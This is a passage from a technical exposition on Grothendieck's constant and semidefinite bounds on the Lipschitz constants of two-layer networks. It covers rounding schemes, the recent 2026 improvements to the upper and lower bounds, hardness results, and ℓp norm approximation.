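The vector p′ consists of the tensor powers of p of orders k = 1, 3, 5 and so on, each multiplied by √(c^k/k!). The vector q′ consists of the same multiples of the tensor powers of q, but with the sign reversed for k = 3, 7, 11 and so on. Each order k then contributes one term of the series, with the correct sign, to p′·q′.

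The lengths determine c. The sign changes make no difference to them, so both vectors have squared length

c + c³/3! + c⁵/5! + … = sinh(c).

This must equal 1, which gives c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.8814. The bound is therefore

K_G ≤ π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.7822.

The sign changes are possible only because every term of the sum pairs a row vector with a column vector, so the two kinds of vector can be transformed differently. If the same vectors appeared on both sides, p′·p′ would have to equal both 1 and sin(c), which is impossible for c below π/2.

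The new vectors have infinitely many entries, but a program does not need to store them because hyperplane rounding depends only on their inner products. These are sin(c p_i·q_j) between a row and a column, sinh(c p_i·p_k) between two rows, and sinh(c q_j·q_k) between two columns. The program fills a matrix with these numbers, factorises it to get finite vectors with one coordinate per row and column of M, and rounds those with a random hyperplane.

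When the rounding is applied to a network's SDP, the column signs form an activation pattern, with all of them flipped if the extra sign τ is −1. The gradient norm of this pattern is on average at least 56.1% of the SDP bound. After solving the SDP, a verifier can therefore sample patterns and keep the one with the largest gradient norm, which gives a lower bound on the formal constant alongside the SDP's upper bound.

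Krivine's transformation makes rounding average the same fraction of the SDP value, 56.1%, on every matrix, but it can do worse than plain rounding on a particular matrix. For |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, the SDP value is 2.828, so Krivine's method averages 1.587, while plain rounding always gives 2. Every sign choice for this matrix gives either 2 or −2, so Krivine's method still finds the optimum in about 90% of draws.

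### Cuts that are not hyperplanes

Krivine conjectured that 1.7822 was the exact value of K_G. Improving on it requires changing the shape of the cut. A Krivine scheme first maps each vector to a point whose k coordinates are its dot products with k random Gaussian vectors. It then assigns signs to these points, using a function f for the rows and a function g for the columns. Both functions must be odd, so that opposite points get opposite signs.

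A scheme's correlation function H(t) is π/2 times the average sign product for a row and a column vector with inner product t. For a hyperplane, H is the arcsine. In general, let a₁, a₃, a₅, … be the coefficients of the inverse function H⁻¹. Krivine's transformation works for any γ with

|a₁|γ + |a₃|γ³ + |a₅|γ⁵ + … ≤ 1,

and it proves K_G ≤ π/(2γ). For the hyperplane, the inverse is the sine and the condition is sinh(γ) ≤ 1, as before.

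Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor refuted Krivine's conjecture in 2011. They used a different cut with a small probability and a hyperplane the rest of the time, and showed that this improves the bound when the probability is small enough. Their argument proves that some improvement exists but not how large it can be, and the gain was so small that they gave no number for it. In 2014 Naor and Regev proved that such mixed schemes can bring the upper bound as close to K_G as desired if k is large enough, so searching for better cuts is sufficient in principle.

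The first explicit improvements to Krivine's bound came in June 2026. Steven Heilman's *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) lowered it by 1.013 × 10⁻⁵. Independently, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2log(1+√2))−10^(−5)*, lowered it by 6.039 × 10⁻⁵. Their simplest scheme cuts the plane along a slightly wavy curve that bends in opposite directions for row and column vectors. A row vector's point (x, y) gets the sign of y − 0.0447h(x), and a column vector's point gets the sign of y + 0.0447h(x), where h(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6. This scheme alone lowers the bound by 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, and an AI-guided search over polynomials of degree up to 9, mixed with the hyperplane, produced the rest of the improvement.

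In August, Saha and colleagues increased the gain to 3.47 × 10⁻⁴ by letting the number of coordinates grow without limit. Applying the polynomial h to each of N separate coordinates, adding the results and dividing by √N gives a sum that, by the central limit theorem, behaves like a single Gaussian coordinate for large N, except that its correlation between two vectors is t³ instead of t. A scheme with thousands of coordinates therefore reduces to one with two or three that have unusual correlations.

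The upper bound fell twice more in the following weeks, first to 1.7805 by Song and Yue. A public note by Ren then proposed a rule with five coordinates, which takes the sign of the sum of the first coordinate and a rippled function of the other four. Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, turned Ren's construction into a proof that K_G < 1.77987164. The proof expands the average sign product as a power series, as in the 3.66 argument above. It computes the coefficients up to degree 403 in interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error, and shows that the remaining coefficients sum to less than 10⁻⁴.

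### Matrices that defeat every rounding

Proving a lower bound on K_G requires matrices whose SDP value is far above the best value signs can achieve. Grothendieck's work implies K_G ≥ π/2, a value that also appears in the ℓ2 problem of the next section. Davie, in an unpublished 1984 manuscript, and Reeds, in 1991, independently raised this bound to 1.6769. Khot and Naor write the improved bound exactly as (π/2)e^(η²), with η ≈ 0.2557. They also mention that Raghavendra and Steurer had found an algorithm to compute K_G to within any ε. Its running time is exp(exp(O(1/ε³))), which is too slow to find even the second digit.

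The Davie–Reeds lower bound stood until March 2026, when two papers improved it slightly. Heilman's *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) raised it by about 10⁻²⁶, and Jones and Malavolta's *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) raised it by about 10⁻¹². Heilman wrote that many of ChatGPT 5.2's suggestions about strategy "were of negative value", but acknowledged its help with some lemmas.

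By August, AI was also contributing to strategy. Saha and colleagues, working with an AI research system they had built for long projects, raised the lower bound to 6π/11 ≈ 1.7136. They showed that no Krivine scheme can prove an upper bound below this number, rather than constructing a bad matrix. This implies that K_G is at least 6π/11 because, by Naor and Regev's theorem, Krivine schemes can prove upper bounds arbitrarily close to K_G.

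The limit on schemes concerns the first two coefficients of the correlation function H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + …. For every pair of odd sign functions, in any number of dimensions,

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

The inequality is tight for a hyperplane, which has b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 1/6. No scheme has b₁ above 1, and any scheme with b₁ close to 1 must also have a cubic term. The proof splits into two parts, one for the region where f and g agree and one for the region where they differ. Where they agree, a large linear part forces a cubic part to appear. Interval arithmetic controls the contribution of the region where they differ.

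A cubic term is costly because it reappears in the inverse function, H⁻¹(z) = z/b₁ − (b₃/b₁⁴)z³ + …. The condition on γ therefore requires at least

γ/b₁ + |b₃|γ³/b₁⁴ ≤ 1.

If b₁ ≤ 11/12, the first term alone forces γ ≤ 11/12. If b₁ is larger, then b₃ ≥ 2(b₁ − 11/12), and substituting γ = 11/12 makes the left side at least 1 because b₁³ ≤ 1 < 2(11/12)³ ≈ 1.54. So γ never exceeds 11/12, and K_G is at least π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11. The lower bound on b₃ is linear in b₁ and b₃, so it also holds for mixtures of schemes and their limits, as Naor and Regev's theorem requires.

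### A game between cuts and matrices

Heilman and colleagues brought the two sides together in October. They treat the constant as the value of a game between someone who chooses a rounding scheme and someone who chooses a hard matrix. Write the scheme's average sign product as c₁t + c₃t³ + c₅t⁵ + …. The tensor-power argument shows that the scheme keeps at least

c₁ − |c₃| − |c₅| − …

of the SDP value. For the plain hyperplane this is 0.273. For Krivine's method it is 0.561, because the transformation removes every term except the first.

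A lower bound on K_G can be proved using an operator on functions of many Gaussian variables. The operator acts like a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns. Any such function is the sum of a constant part, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The operator leaves the linear part unchanged, multiplies the part of each odd degree m ≥ 3 by a chosen number q_m between −1 and 1, and removes the even parts. For any choice of the q_m, unit vectors can reach a value close to 1. If signs can reach at most v, then K_G ≥ 1/v.

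They prove that the largest fraction any scheme can keep equals the smallest v any operator allows, and that both equal 1/K_G. An optimal operator also helps in finding good schemes, because a near-optimal scheme must draw mostly on sign functions that score almost as well as possible against that operator.

This led to a search that alternates between the two players. One step looks for the sign functions that do best against the current operator and adds them to a pool. The next solves a linear program for the operator that is hardest for the whole pool. At the end, the best scheme and the best operator both suggested that K_G ≈ 1.779.

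Turning this estimate into a proof was harder, because finding the best signs for a given operator is the same kind of NP-hard problem that the SDP was meant to avoid. The attempts to certify the search's own results did not finish. Heilman and colleagues used simpler schemes and operators instead, with AI-assisted certificates that consist of thousands of numerical inequalities. These give

1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799.

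The interval from Saha and colleagues is therefore out of date. Guarantees that use 1.7818 or 1.783 remain valid, but 1.7799 can replace those figures. For a formal constant of 100, the SDP bound is at most 178.0 instead of 178.2, a difference too small to matter for verification. The new lower bound also shows that the ratio can never improve by more than 0.4%.

| Date | Lower bound | Upper bound | Found by |
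|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1.5708 | 2.3013 | Grothendieck |
| 1977 | | 1.78221 | Krivine |
| 1984, 1991 | 1.67696 | | Davie; Reeds |
| 2011 | | below 1.78221, amount not stated | Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor |
| June 2026 | | 1.78215 | Li and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1.7136 | 1.78187 | Saha and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 1.773 | 1.7799 | Heilman and colleagues |

Networks with very few inputs have a better guarantee. The matrix M has one row per input, so d inputs give d row vectors p_i, which span at most d dimensions. The best column vector q_j points along the sum of the M_ij p_i, which lies in the same space. The SDP therefore has an optimal solution in at most d dimensions, and its ratio is at most K_G(d), the Grothendieck constant for d-dimensional vectors. K_G(1) is 1, so the SDP is exact for networks with one input. For two inputs the ratio is at most K_G(2) =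 √2, and |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| attains this bound. *Heuristic lower bounds on real Grothendieck constants of finite and infinite order* (2026) reports that K_G(1) and K_G(2) are the only values known exactly. The limit on dimension helps little for an image with hundreds of pixels.

### Why no polynomial-time method does better

Raghavendra and Steurer's 2009 hardness result, which assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, including SDPs with extra constraints and methods that use no SDP. Khot and Naor remark that Raghavendra and Steurer proved this without knowing the value of K_G.

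Their reduction turns an operator that is hard for the SDP into inputs that are hard for every algorithm. It starts from a system of Unique Games equations, each linking two variables that can take any of k values. The equations are "unique" because, for each value of one variable, exactly one value of the other satisfies the equation.

Give every variable a table of signs, with one entry for each vector z of k signs. To record that a variable has its ℓ-th value, fill in its table so that the entry at z is simply z_ℓ, the ℓ-th sign of z. Then build a large matrix that compares the tables of linked variables using the hard operator. There are three kinds of table to consider:

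- Tables that record an assignment satisfying nearly all the equations score close to 1, because z_ℓ is a linear function of z and the operator leaves linear functions alone.
- Tables that depend only slightly on each coordinate of z behave like functions of Gaussian variables, and the operator limits their score to about 1/K_G.
- If tables score noticeably more than 1/K_G, some of them must depend strongly on a few coordinates. Those coordinates then suggest values for the variables that satisfy a substantial share of the equations.

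So the ∞→1 norm of the large matrix is close to 1 if almost all the equations can be satisfied at once, and at most about 1/K_G if almost none can. An algorithm with a ratio below K_G could distinguish these cases, which is NP-hard if the conjecture is true.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, in a manuscript titled *The Unique Games Theorem* and dated 23 September. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) gives the exact statement. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, a polynomial-time procedure converts any 3SAT formula into a system of Unique Games equations over a fixed, finite set of values. If some assignment makes the formula true, then some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations. If no assignment does, then no choice of values satisfies more than a fraction δ. Deciding whether a 3SAT formula can be true is NP-complete,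 so telling the two kinds of system apart is NP-hard. The values are strings of bits, and each equation fixes the difference between two strings, whereas Khot and Naor state the conjecture with numbers modulo a prime.

Raghavendra and Steurer's result therefore now shows that approximating the ∞→1 norm of a matrix within a factor of K_G − ε is NP-hard for every ε > 0. Given the new bounds on K_G, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio below 1.773 unless P = NP. Before the proof, this was known only for ratios below 13/12 ≈ 1.083.

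The release also contains hardness proofs that do not use the conjecture, including one for MAXCUT. The *OpenAI Math Collection* page lists three other problems with direct proofs, but the ∞→1 norm is not among them. Alon and Naor showed that MAXCUT is a special case of computing the cut norm, which has the same approximation limits as the ∞→1 norm. Since the new MAXCUT result rules out any ratio better than Goemans and Williamson's 0.8786, it also rules out ratios below 1/0.8786 ≈ 1.138 for the ∞→1 norm. Ruling out ratios between 1.138 and K_G depends on the Unique Games theorem.

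### How well people understand the theorem

Xie counts 475 files in the Lean proof. They cover the full statement and prove from scratch several deep theorems that the argument uses, including the PCP theorem, the foundation of most results on hardness of approximation. Raghavendra and Steurer's own reduction is a separate step that relies on their 2009 paper.

Human understanding is well behind the machine check. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the new proofs. He quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. On first reading, she could not follow the manuscript without help from an AI, and she described its central construction as a completely new and bizarre code.

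Xie's survey describes that construction in more detail. The construction hides each answer, a string of bits, inside a much longer string, from which a nonlinear rule recovers it. Random noise on the long string rarely changes the recovered answer, so a correct assignment still satisfies nearly all the equations. But the noise disrupts almost every strategy that is not based on such an assignment. The proof can therefore use a theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra, which earlier attempts had failed to apply to this problem.

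On 1 December 2026, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues still marked which of their theorems in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* use the Unique Games Conjecture, although all of them now need only P ≠ NP. They build on a 2008 theorem by Raghavendra, which shows that if the conjecture is true, the basic SDP is optimal for every problem of satisfying as many constraints of a fixed type as possible.

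The theorem concerns the worst case over all matrices, so it is compatible with the errors below 6% that Wang and colleagues measured on small trained networks. It also does not provide a hard network that anyone could build, because the reduction, though polynomial, is far too large to carry out. According to Xie, both the exponent in the reduction's running time and the number of possible values grow like a tower of repeated exponentials as the noise becomes less likely to change an answer. Xie adds that this growth makes the theorem consistent with an algorithm by Arora, Barak and Steurer, which solves Unique Games in less than exponential time. The ratio can also be better for special classes of matrices, such as positive semidefinite matrices, for which the same SDP is always within a factor of π/2 ≈ 1.571.

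## Two-layer networks under ℓ2 and other ℓp perturbations

For ℓ2 perturbations, the semidefinite bound exceeds the formal constant by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.2533. Unlike K_G, this factor has a known exact value, and no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on it unless P = NP. Polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the formal constant within a constant factor for every p > 2, but not for 1 < p < 2 unless P = NP. At p = 1, a few sums give the formal constant exactly.

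### From gradient length to a quadratic form

The extra sign τ that turned the formal ℓ∞ constant into a matrix norm works for any way of measuring the gradient. With M = [A | Ae] as before,

formal ℓp constant = ½ ‖M‖∞→q,

where ‖M‖∞→q is the largest ℓq norm of Ms over sign vectors s. The construction in the other direction also carries over. For any matrix B with columns b₁, …, b_n, the network |b₁·x| + … + |b_n·x| has formal ℓp constant ‖B‖∞→q. Approximating formal constants is therefore exactly as hard as approximating these norms.

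For ℓ2 perturbations q is also 2, and squaring removes the root from the norm. If m_i is the i-th column of M, then

‖Ms‖₂² = Σ (m_i·m_j) s_i s_j = sᵀQs, where Q = MᵀM.

The matrix Q is positive semidefinite, since zᵀQz is the squared length of Mz. Wang and colleagues relax this problem in the usual way, replacing the products s_i s_j with the entries of a matrix X:

SDP bound = ½ √(max tr(QX)) subject to X ⪰ 0 and X_kk = 1 for every k.

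This program needs no vectors for the inputs, so X has only n + 1 rows. For an MNIST network with 256 hidden units, X has 257 rows instead of the ℓ∞ program's 1,041, and the average solving time falls from 70.9 to 4.1 seconds.

The ℓ2 SDP bound is exact for the network |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, on which the ℓ∞ program was 41% too high. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal and each have squared length 2, so the cross terms vanish and the objective is 2 + 2 = 4 for any choice of unit vectors. The SDP bound and the true ℓ2 constant are both √4 = 2.

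### Nesterov's theorem

Goemans and Williamson's ratio for MAXCUT applies to a special family of positive semidefinite matrices, the Laplacians of graphs with nonnegative edge weights. In 1998 Yurii Nesterov analysed the same relaxation for all positive semidefinite matrices. He proved that

max over signs of sᵀQs ≥ (2/π) · max tr(QX).

Rietz proved the underlying inequality, called the little Grothendieck inequality, in 1974. Its proof uses the random hyperplane from the previous section but doesn't need Krivine's transformation.

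Let X be an optimal solution, and let v₁, …, v_{n+1} be unit vectors with v_i·v_j = X_ij. Draw a random normal vector g and set s_i to the sign of g·v_i. The average of s_i s_j is (2/π) arcsin(X_ij), so the average of the whole objective is

(2/π) tr(Q arcsin[X]),

where arcsin[X] is the matrix obtained by applying the arcsine to each entry of X separately. It remains to show that tr(Q arcsin[X]) is at least tr(QX).

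The power series of the arcsine gives

arcsin[X] − X = X^[3]/6 + 3X^[5]/40 + …,

where X^[k] has entries X_ij^k. Each of these matrices is positive semidefinite, because X_ij^k = (v_i·v_j)^k is the inner product of the k-th tensor powers of v_i and v_j. The coefficients are all positive, so arcsin[X] − X is positive semidefinite too.

For any positive semidefinite matrix P, tr(QP) = tr(MᵀMP) = tr(MPMᵀ). The diagonal entries of MPMᵀ have the form zᵀPz, where z is a row of M, so they are nonnegative and tr(QP) ≥ 0. Taking P = arcsin[X] − X gives tr(Q arcsin[X]) ≥ tr(QX). The random signs therefore achieve at least (2/π) tr(QX) on average, so some choice of signs achieves at least that much, which proves the theorem.

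The cubic and higher terms of the arcsine, which Krivine had to remove, can only increase the rounded value here.

Nesterov's inequality bounds the square of the constant, so the ratio for the constant itself is the square root of π/2:

formal ℓ2 constant ≤ SDP bound ≤ √(π/2) · formal ℓ2 constant.

The bound certifies at least 79.8% of the radius that the formal constant would, compared with 56% for ℓ∞. The guarantee for rounded patterns also improves, with their squared gradient length averaging at least 63.7% of the squared SDP bound. The best of many samples should therefore have a gradient length of at least about 0.8 times the bound.

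### Networks that reach the ratio

The network with three weight vectors at 120°, whose SDP bound was 6% too high, starts a family that shows how the error grows. Because its weight vectors sum to zero, the network equals half of |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|. The family generalizes this sum to f(x) = |b₁·x| + … + |b_m·x|, where the b_r are m unit vectors in the plane, spaced at angles of π/m.

The formal constant is the length of the longest signed sum of the b_r, which is 1/sin(π/(2m)). The vectors b_r are an optimal solution of the SDP. Their objective value is the sum of (b_i·b_j)² over all i and j, which is m²/2, so the SDP bound is its square root, m/√2. The ratio of the SDP bound to the formal constant is 1 for m = 2, 1.061 for m = 3 and 1.106 for m = 10, and it approaches π/(2√2) ≈ 1.111 as m grows.

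More inputs make the error larger. If N unit vectors are spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, the SDP bound is N/√d, and the formal constant is N times the average absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector. In three dimensions this average is ½, so the ratio of the SDP bound to the formal constant is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. In high dimensions, a single coordinate is nearly normal with variance 1/d, so the average is close to √(2/(πd)) and the ratio approaches √(π/2). Therefore no analysis can prove an approximation ratio below √(π/2) for this SDP that holds in every dimension.

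### The bound on trained networks

Wang and colleagues ran the ℓ2 program on two-layer MNIST networks of the same five sizes as in their ℓ∞ tests. They again searched all patterns only for the two smallest sizes.

| Hidden units | SDP bound | Search of all patterns | Sampled lower bound | SDP ÷ sampled | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 1.001 | 11.035 |
| 16 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 8.795 | 1.001 | 13.936 |
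| 64 | 12.573 | | 11.901 | 1.056 | 22.501 |
| 128 | 15.205 | | 13.030 | 1.167 | 30.972 |
| 256 | 18.590 | | 14.610 | 1.272 | 35.716 |

On the two smallest networks, the SDP overestimates the formal constant by less than 0.1%, whereas the ℓ∞ program's estimate is more than 5% too high.

At 256 units, the SDP bound is 18.590, which is 1.272 times the largest gradient norm found in 200,000 samples. By the theorem, the SDP bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.2533 times the formal constant, so the formal constant is at least 18.590/1.2533 ≈ 14.83. The largest sampled gradient norm is below this value, so sampling underestimates the formal constant.

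Wang and colleagues take the small gaps as evidence that the true and formal constants of two-layer networks are close. The results for the two smallest networks support this, but given the data, the formal constant of the largest network could exceed the true one by up to 27%.

The norm product is also closer to the SDP bound under ℓ2. At 256 units it is 1.92 times the SDP bound, compared with 6.3 times under ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's training method, which relies on norm products, works for ℓ2 perturbations but not for ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues also show that LipSDP, an earlier program for networks of any depth, is the dual of their ℓ2 program in the two-layer case. The two programs gave identical bounds on all five networks.

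### Why √(π/2) is optimal

*Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) proved that approximating the ∞→2 norm within any factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard. Khot and Naor had earlier proved the same limit under the Unique Games Conjecture. The 2014 proof does not use the conjecture, so it does not depend on the machine-written proof of October 2026.

The hardness proof starts from a problem called Label Cover. An instance is a graph in which each vertex must receive one of n labels. Every edge has two maps, one for each endpoint, that send labels to a smaller set of colours. A labelling satisfies an edge if both endpoints' labels map to the same colour. It is NP-hard to distinguish between graphs where some labelling satisfies every edge and graphs where no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges.

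Briët and colleagues give each vertex v a vector a_v with n real entries. The vector with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere stands for label i. For each edge and each colour, a linear equation requires the entries with that colour to have the same sum at both endpoints. If a labelling satisfies every edge, its vectors solve all these equations.

The objective is the average of |Z·a_v| over all vertices v and all vectors Z of n signs, while the squared lengths of the a_v must average 1. Two kinds of vector behave differently:

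- If a_v has a single entry equal to 1, then |Z·a_v| is always 1.
- If a_v has many small entries, then Z·a_v is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, and its average absolute value is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times the length of a_v.

So a labelling that satisfies every edge gives an objective of 1. Conversely, an objective noticeably above 0.798 forces a substantial share of the vertices to have vectors with a few large entries. Picking one of these entries at random as each vertex's label then satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges. The linear equations ensure this, because a large entry at one endpoint must be balanced by a large entry of the same colour at the other. (The argument needs graphs in which two large entries at a vertex rarely share a colour, and Label Cover remains NP-hard on such graphs.)

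The maximum is therefore either at least 1 or at most slightly above 0.798, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. The objective uses the ℓ2 norm for input vectors and the ℓ1 norm for the results, so its maximum is a 2→1 norm. A matrix's 2→1 norm equals its transpose's ∞→2 norm, and the network built from absolute values shows that the same limit applies to formal ℓ2 constants.

The result also implies a stronger limit for ℓ∞ that doesn't depend on the Unique Games theorem. If Q = BᵀB, then tᵀQs = (Bt)·(Bs) is maximized with t = s, so the ∞→1 norm of Q is the square of the ∞→2 norm of B. An algorithm with a ratio below π/2 for the ∞→1 norm would therefore give a ratio below √(π/2) for the ∞→2 norm. The limit established for ℓ∞ before October 2026 was thus π/2 ≈ 1.571, not 13/12, and only ratios between 1.571 and K_G depend on the Unique Games theorem.

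### Norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

For p between 2 and ∞, the dual exponent q lies between 1 and 2. The relaxation again replaces each sign s_j with a unit vector q_j, and it maximises

(Σ_i ‖Σ_j M_ij q_j‖^q)^(1/q),

where the double bars denote ordinary length. Each squared length is linear in X, so each term of the outer sum is a linear function of X raised to the power q/2. For q ≤ 2 this power is at most 1, which makes the sum concave, and standard methods can maximise a concave function over the allowed matrices X. For q above 2, the sum is convex and this approach fails. At q = 1 and q = 2 the program gives the same bounds as the two SDPs above.

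Nesterov's work implies that this relaxation has ratio K_G for every p ≥ 2, as Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding*. The reason is short. Let V be the value of the relaxation. By Hölder's inequality, there are non-negative weights λ_i with ℓp norm 1, and unit vectors p_i, such that

V = Σ λ_i M_ij p_i·q_j.

Applying Grothendieck's inequality to the matrix with entries λ_i M_ij gives signs t_i and s_j for which Σ λ_i M_ij t_i s_j is at least V/K_G. The weights λ_i t_i still have ℓp norm 1, so Hölder's inequality shows that this sum is at most ‖Ms‖_q. Hence V ≤ K_G ‖M‖∞→q.

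At p = 2 the ratio K_G is far from the best possible, so one would expect a ratio between √(π/2) and K_G for p slightly above 2. Daureen Steinberg found such a ratio in a 2005 thesis, using a variant of the same relaxation. It is √(π/2) · γ_p for the formal ℓp constant, where the Gaussian norm γ_p is the p-th root of the average of |g|^p for a standard normal g. For example, γ₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, γ₂ = 1 and γ₄ ≈ 1.316.

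To prove it for the relaxation above, we round only the columns to signs. Let s_j be the sign of g·q_j, where g is now a random normal vector, and let h_i = λ_i g·p_i for each row i. The average of h_i s_j is exactly √(2/π) λ_i p_i·q_j, with no arcsine, so the average of Σ M_ij h_i s_j is √(2/π) V. This sum is always at most ‖h‖_p ‖M‖∞→q, and the average of ‖h‖_p is at most γ_p, so V ≤ √(π/2) γ_p ‖M‖∞→q.

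At p = 2 this is a second proof of the ratio √(π/2). It also gives sharper ratios for networks with few inputs, because with d inputs one can take all the vectors in d dimensions and replace g with a random unit vector. The ratio is then 1.111 for two inputs and 1.155 for three. The evenly spread networks above show that these ratios are the best possible for this SDP.

Steinberg's ratio grows without limit as p increases, because γ_p does, and it passes K_G near p = 4.8. Bhattiprolu and colleagues improved the middle of the range by generalising Krivine's method. They transform the vectors first and then round each column to a sign. Each row gets the sign of g·p_i times |g·p_i|^(q−1), and they rescale these numbers to have ℓp norm 1. At q = 1 this is ordinary hyperplane rounding, and at q = 2 it keeps the normal variable itself. A family of hypergeometric functions takes the place of the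 arcsine, and the inverses of these functions have no simple formula. By bounding the inverses' power series, they obtained the ratio

1.00863 / (ln(1 + √2) γ₁ γ_q) ≈ 1.434/γ_q.

They believe that the factor 1.00863 comes from their analysis and that the true ratio is smaller. Of the three ratios, Steinberg's is the smallest up to about p = 4, theirs is the smallest between about p = 4 and p = 30, and K_G is the smallest beyond that.

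### How far these ratios could improve

In *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio below

1/(γ₁γ_q) = √(π/2)/γ_q

for the ∞→q norm with q ≤ 2, unless P = NP. This limit is √(π/2) at q = 2, where it matches the SDP, and π/2 at q = 1.

They adapt the Label Cover reduction to produce a symmetric matrix H. Each norm averages over entries instead of summing them, so every sign vector has norm 1. If some labelling satisfies every edge, there is a sign vector x with Hx = x. If every labelling fails on almost all edges, the 2→q norm of H is at most about γ_q for every q below 2. Because H is symmetric, its ∞→2 norm equals its 2→1 norm, so it is at most about γ₁ in this second case.

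We now apply H twice. In the satisfiable case, H²x = x, so the ∞→q norm of H² is at least 1. In the other case, the first application shrinks the norm to at most γ₁, and the second multiplies it by at most γ_q. The gap between the cases is therefore at least 1/(γ₁γ_q).

For p = 3, Steinberg's approximation ratio is 1.465, and achieving a ratio below 1.385 is NP-hard. For p = 10, the two numbers are 1.744 and 1.523. The same hardness construction cannot close the gap at the ℓ∞ end. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) notes that the construction's hard matrices are positive semidefinite, and that the ∞→1 norm of such matrices can be approximated within π/2 in polynomial time. Raghavendra and Steurer's stronger limit at q = 1 requires matrices that are not positive semidefinite.

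### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

When p lies strictly between 1 and 2, q is finite and above 2, and no constant ratio is possible. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010) proved in *Approximating Matrix p-norms* that approximating the ∞→q norm within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also ruled out the factor 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, running in time 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. This factor, called almost polynomial, grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this result, because it does not imply that NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms, which would be much faster.

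Their proof shows why the threshold is 2. It encodes MAXCUT in a q→q norm, the largest ratio of ‖Ax‖_q to ‖x‖_q, where x can be any real vector. To represent a cut, the entries of x should all have the same absolute value, with their signs marking the two sides. The matrix enforces this through the expression

(|1 + x|^q + |1 − x|^q) / (1 + |x|^q).

Its value is 2 at x = 0 and 2^(q−1) at x = ±1. For q above 2, the maximum is at ±1, so maximising it favours sign values. For q below 2, the value at 0 is larger, so the encoding no longer works.

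This gives hardness for a ratio slightly above 1. To amplify it, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan use the Kronecker product A ⊗ A, a larger matrix containing all products of two entries of A. Its q→q norm is the square of the original one. A k-fold product therefore raises a gap of 1.01 to 1.01^k, which exceeds any constant for large enough k. Finally, they transfer the result to the ∞→q norm. When a good cut exists, a vector of signs achieves the large value once the variables have been rescaled, so limiting each entry to the range from −1 to 1 does not reduce that value. When there is no good cut, this limit keeps the weighted ℓq norm of x no larger than that of a sign vector, so the upper bound still holds.

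Bhattiprolu and colleagues found a more modular proof that assembles the hard matrix from general tools:

1. The Label Cover reduction shows that the q→2 norm is NP-hard to approximate within some constant above 1. This is the 2→p result for the transposed matrix.
2. Multiplying by a tall random matrix G with normal entries turns the q→2 norm into a q→q norm. With high probability, ‖Gz‖_q is almost exactly proportional to the ordinary length of z, for all vectors z at once.
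3. Kronecker products amplify the gap, as before.
4. Transposing gives a p→p norm with p below 2. A second random matrix R then has ‖Rz‖₁ ≈ ‖z‖_p for every z, which turns the p→p norm into a p→1 norm. Transposing once more gives the ∞→q norm.

The matrix R in the last step uses p-stable random numbers Z₁, Z₂, …, which are defined by the property that z₁Z₁ + z₂Z₂ + … has the same distribution as ‖z‖_p Z₁. The average absolute value of this sum is therefore proportional to ‖z‖_p, and averaging over many independent rows estimates it accurately. Normal variables have this property for p = 2. Bhattiprolu and colleagues state their final theorem only for finite exponents on both sides, but this embedding also works for ℓ1, the case needed for networks.

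The amplification has to come first because the q→q norm of a Kronecker product equals the product of its factors' q→q norms, while the same does not hold in general for ∞→q norms. The proof uses random matrices, so its conclusion needs a slightly stronger assumption than Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan's, namely that NP has no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms.

A verifier can still compute sound bounds for these norms, with a ratio that depends on the number of inputs d. Since ‖v‖_q ≤ ‖v‖₂ for q above 2, the ℓ2 SDP bound is also valid for the formal ℓp constant, and its ratio is at most √(π/2) · d^(1/2−1/q). Multiplying the formal ℓ1 constant, which is easy to compute, by d^(1/q) gives another sound bound, with ratio at most d^(1/q). For an image with 784 pixels, the better of the two bounds is always within a factor of 6 of the formal constant, and for p = 1.5 the ℓ2 bound is within a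 factor of 3.8. Steinberg's thesis gives an algorithm that works for every pair of norms, with a ratio that grows only as the 25/128 power of the larger matrix dimension.

### The easy case of ℓ1

For ℓ1 perturbations, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Entry i of Ay is a sum of the numbers in row i of A over the units that are on. To make it as large as possible, switch on exactly the units with positive entries in that row, and to make it as negative as possible, switch on those with negative entries. So

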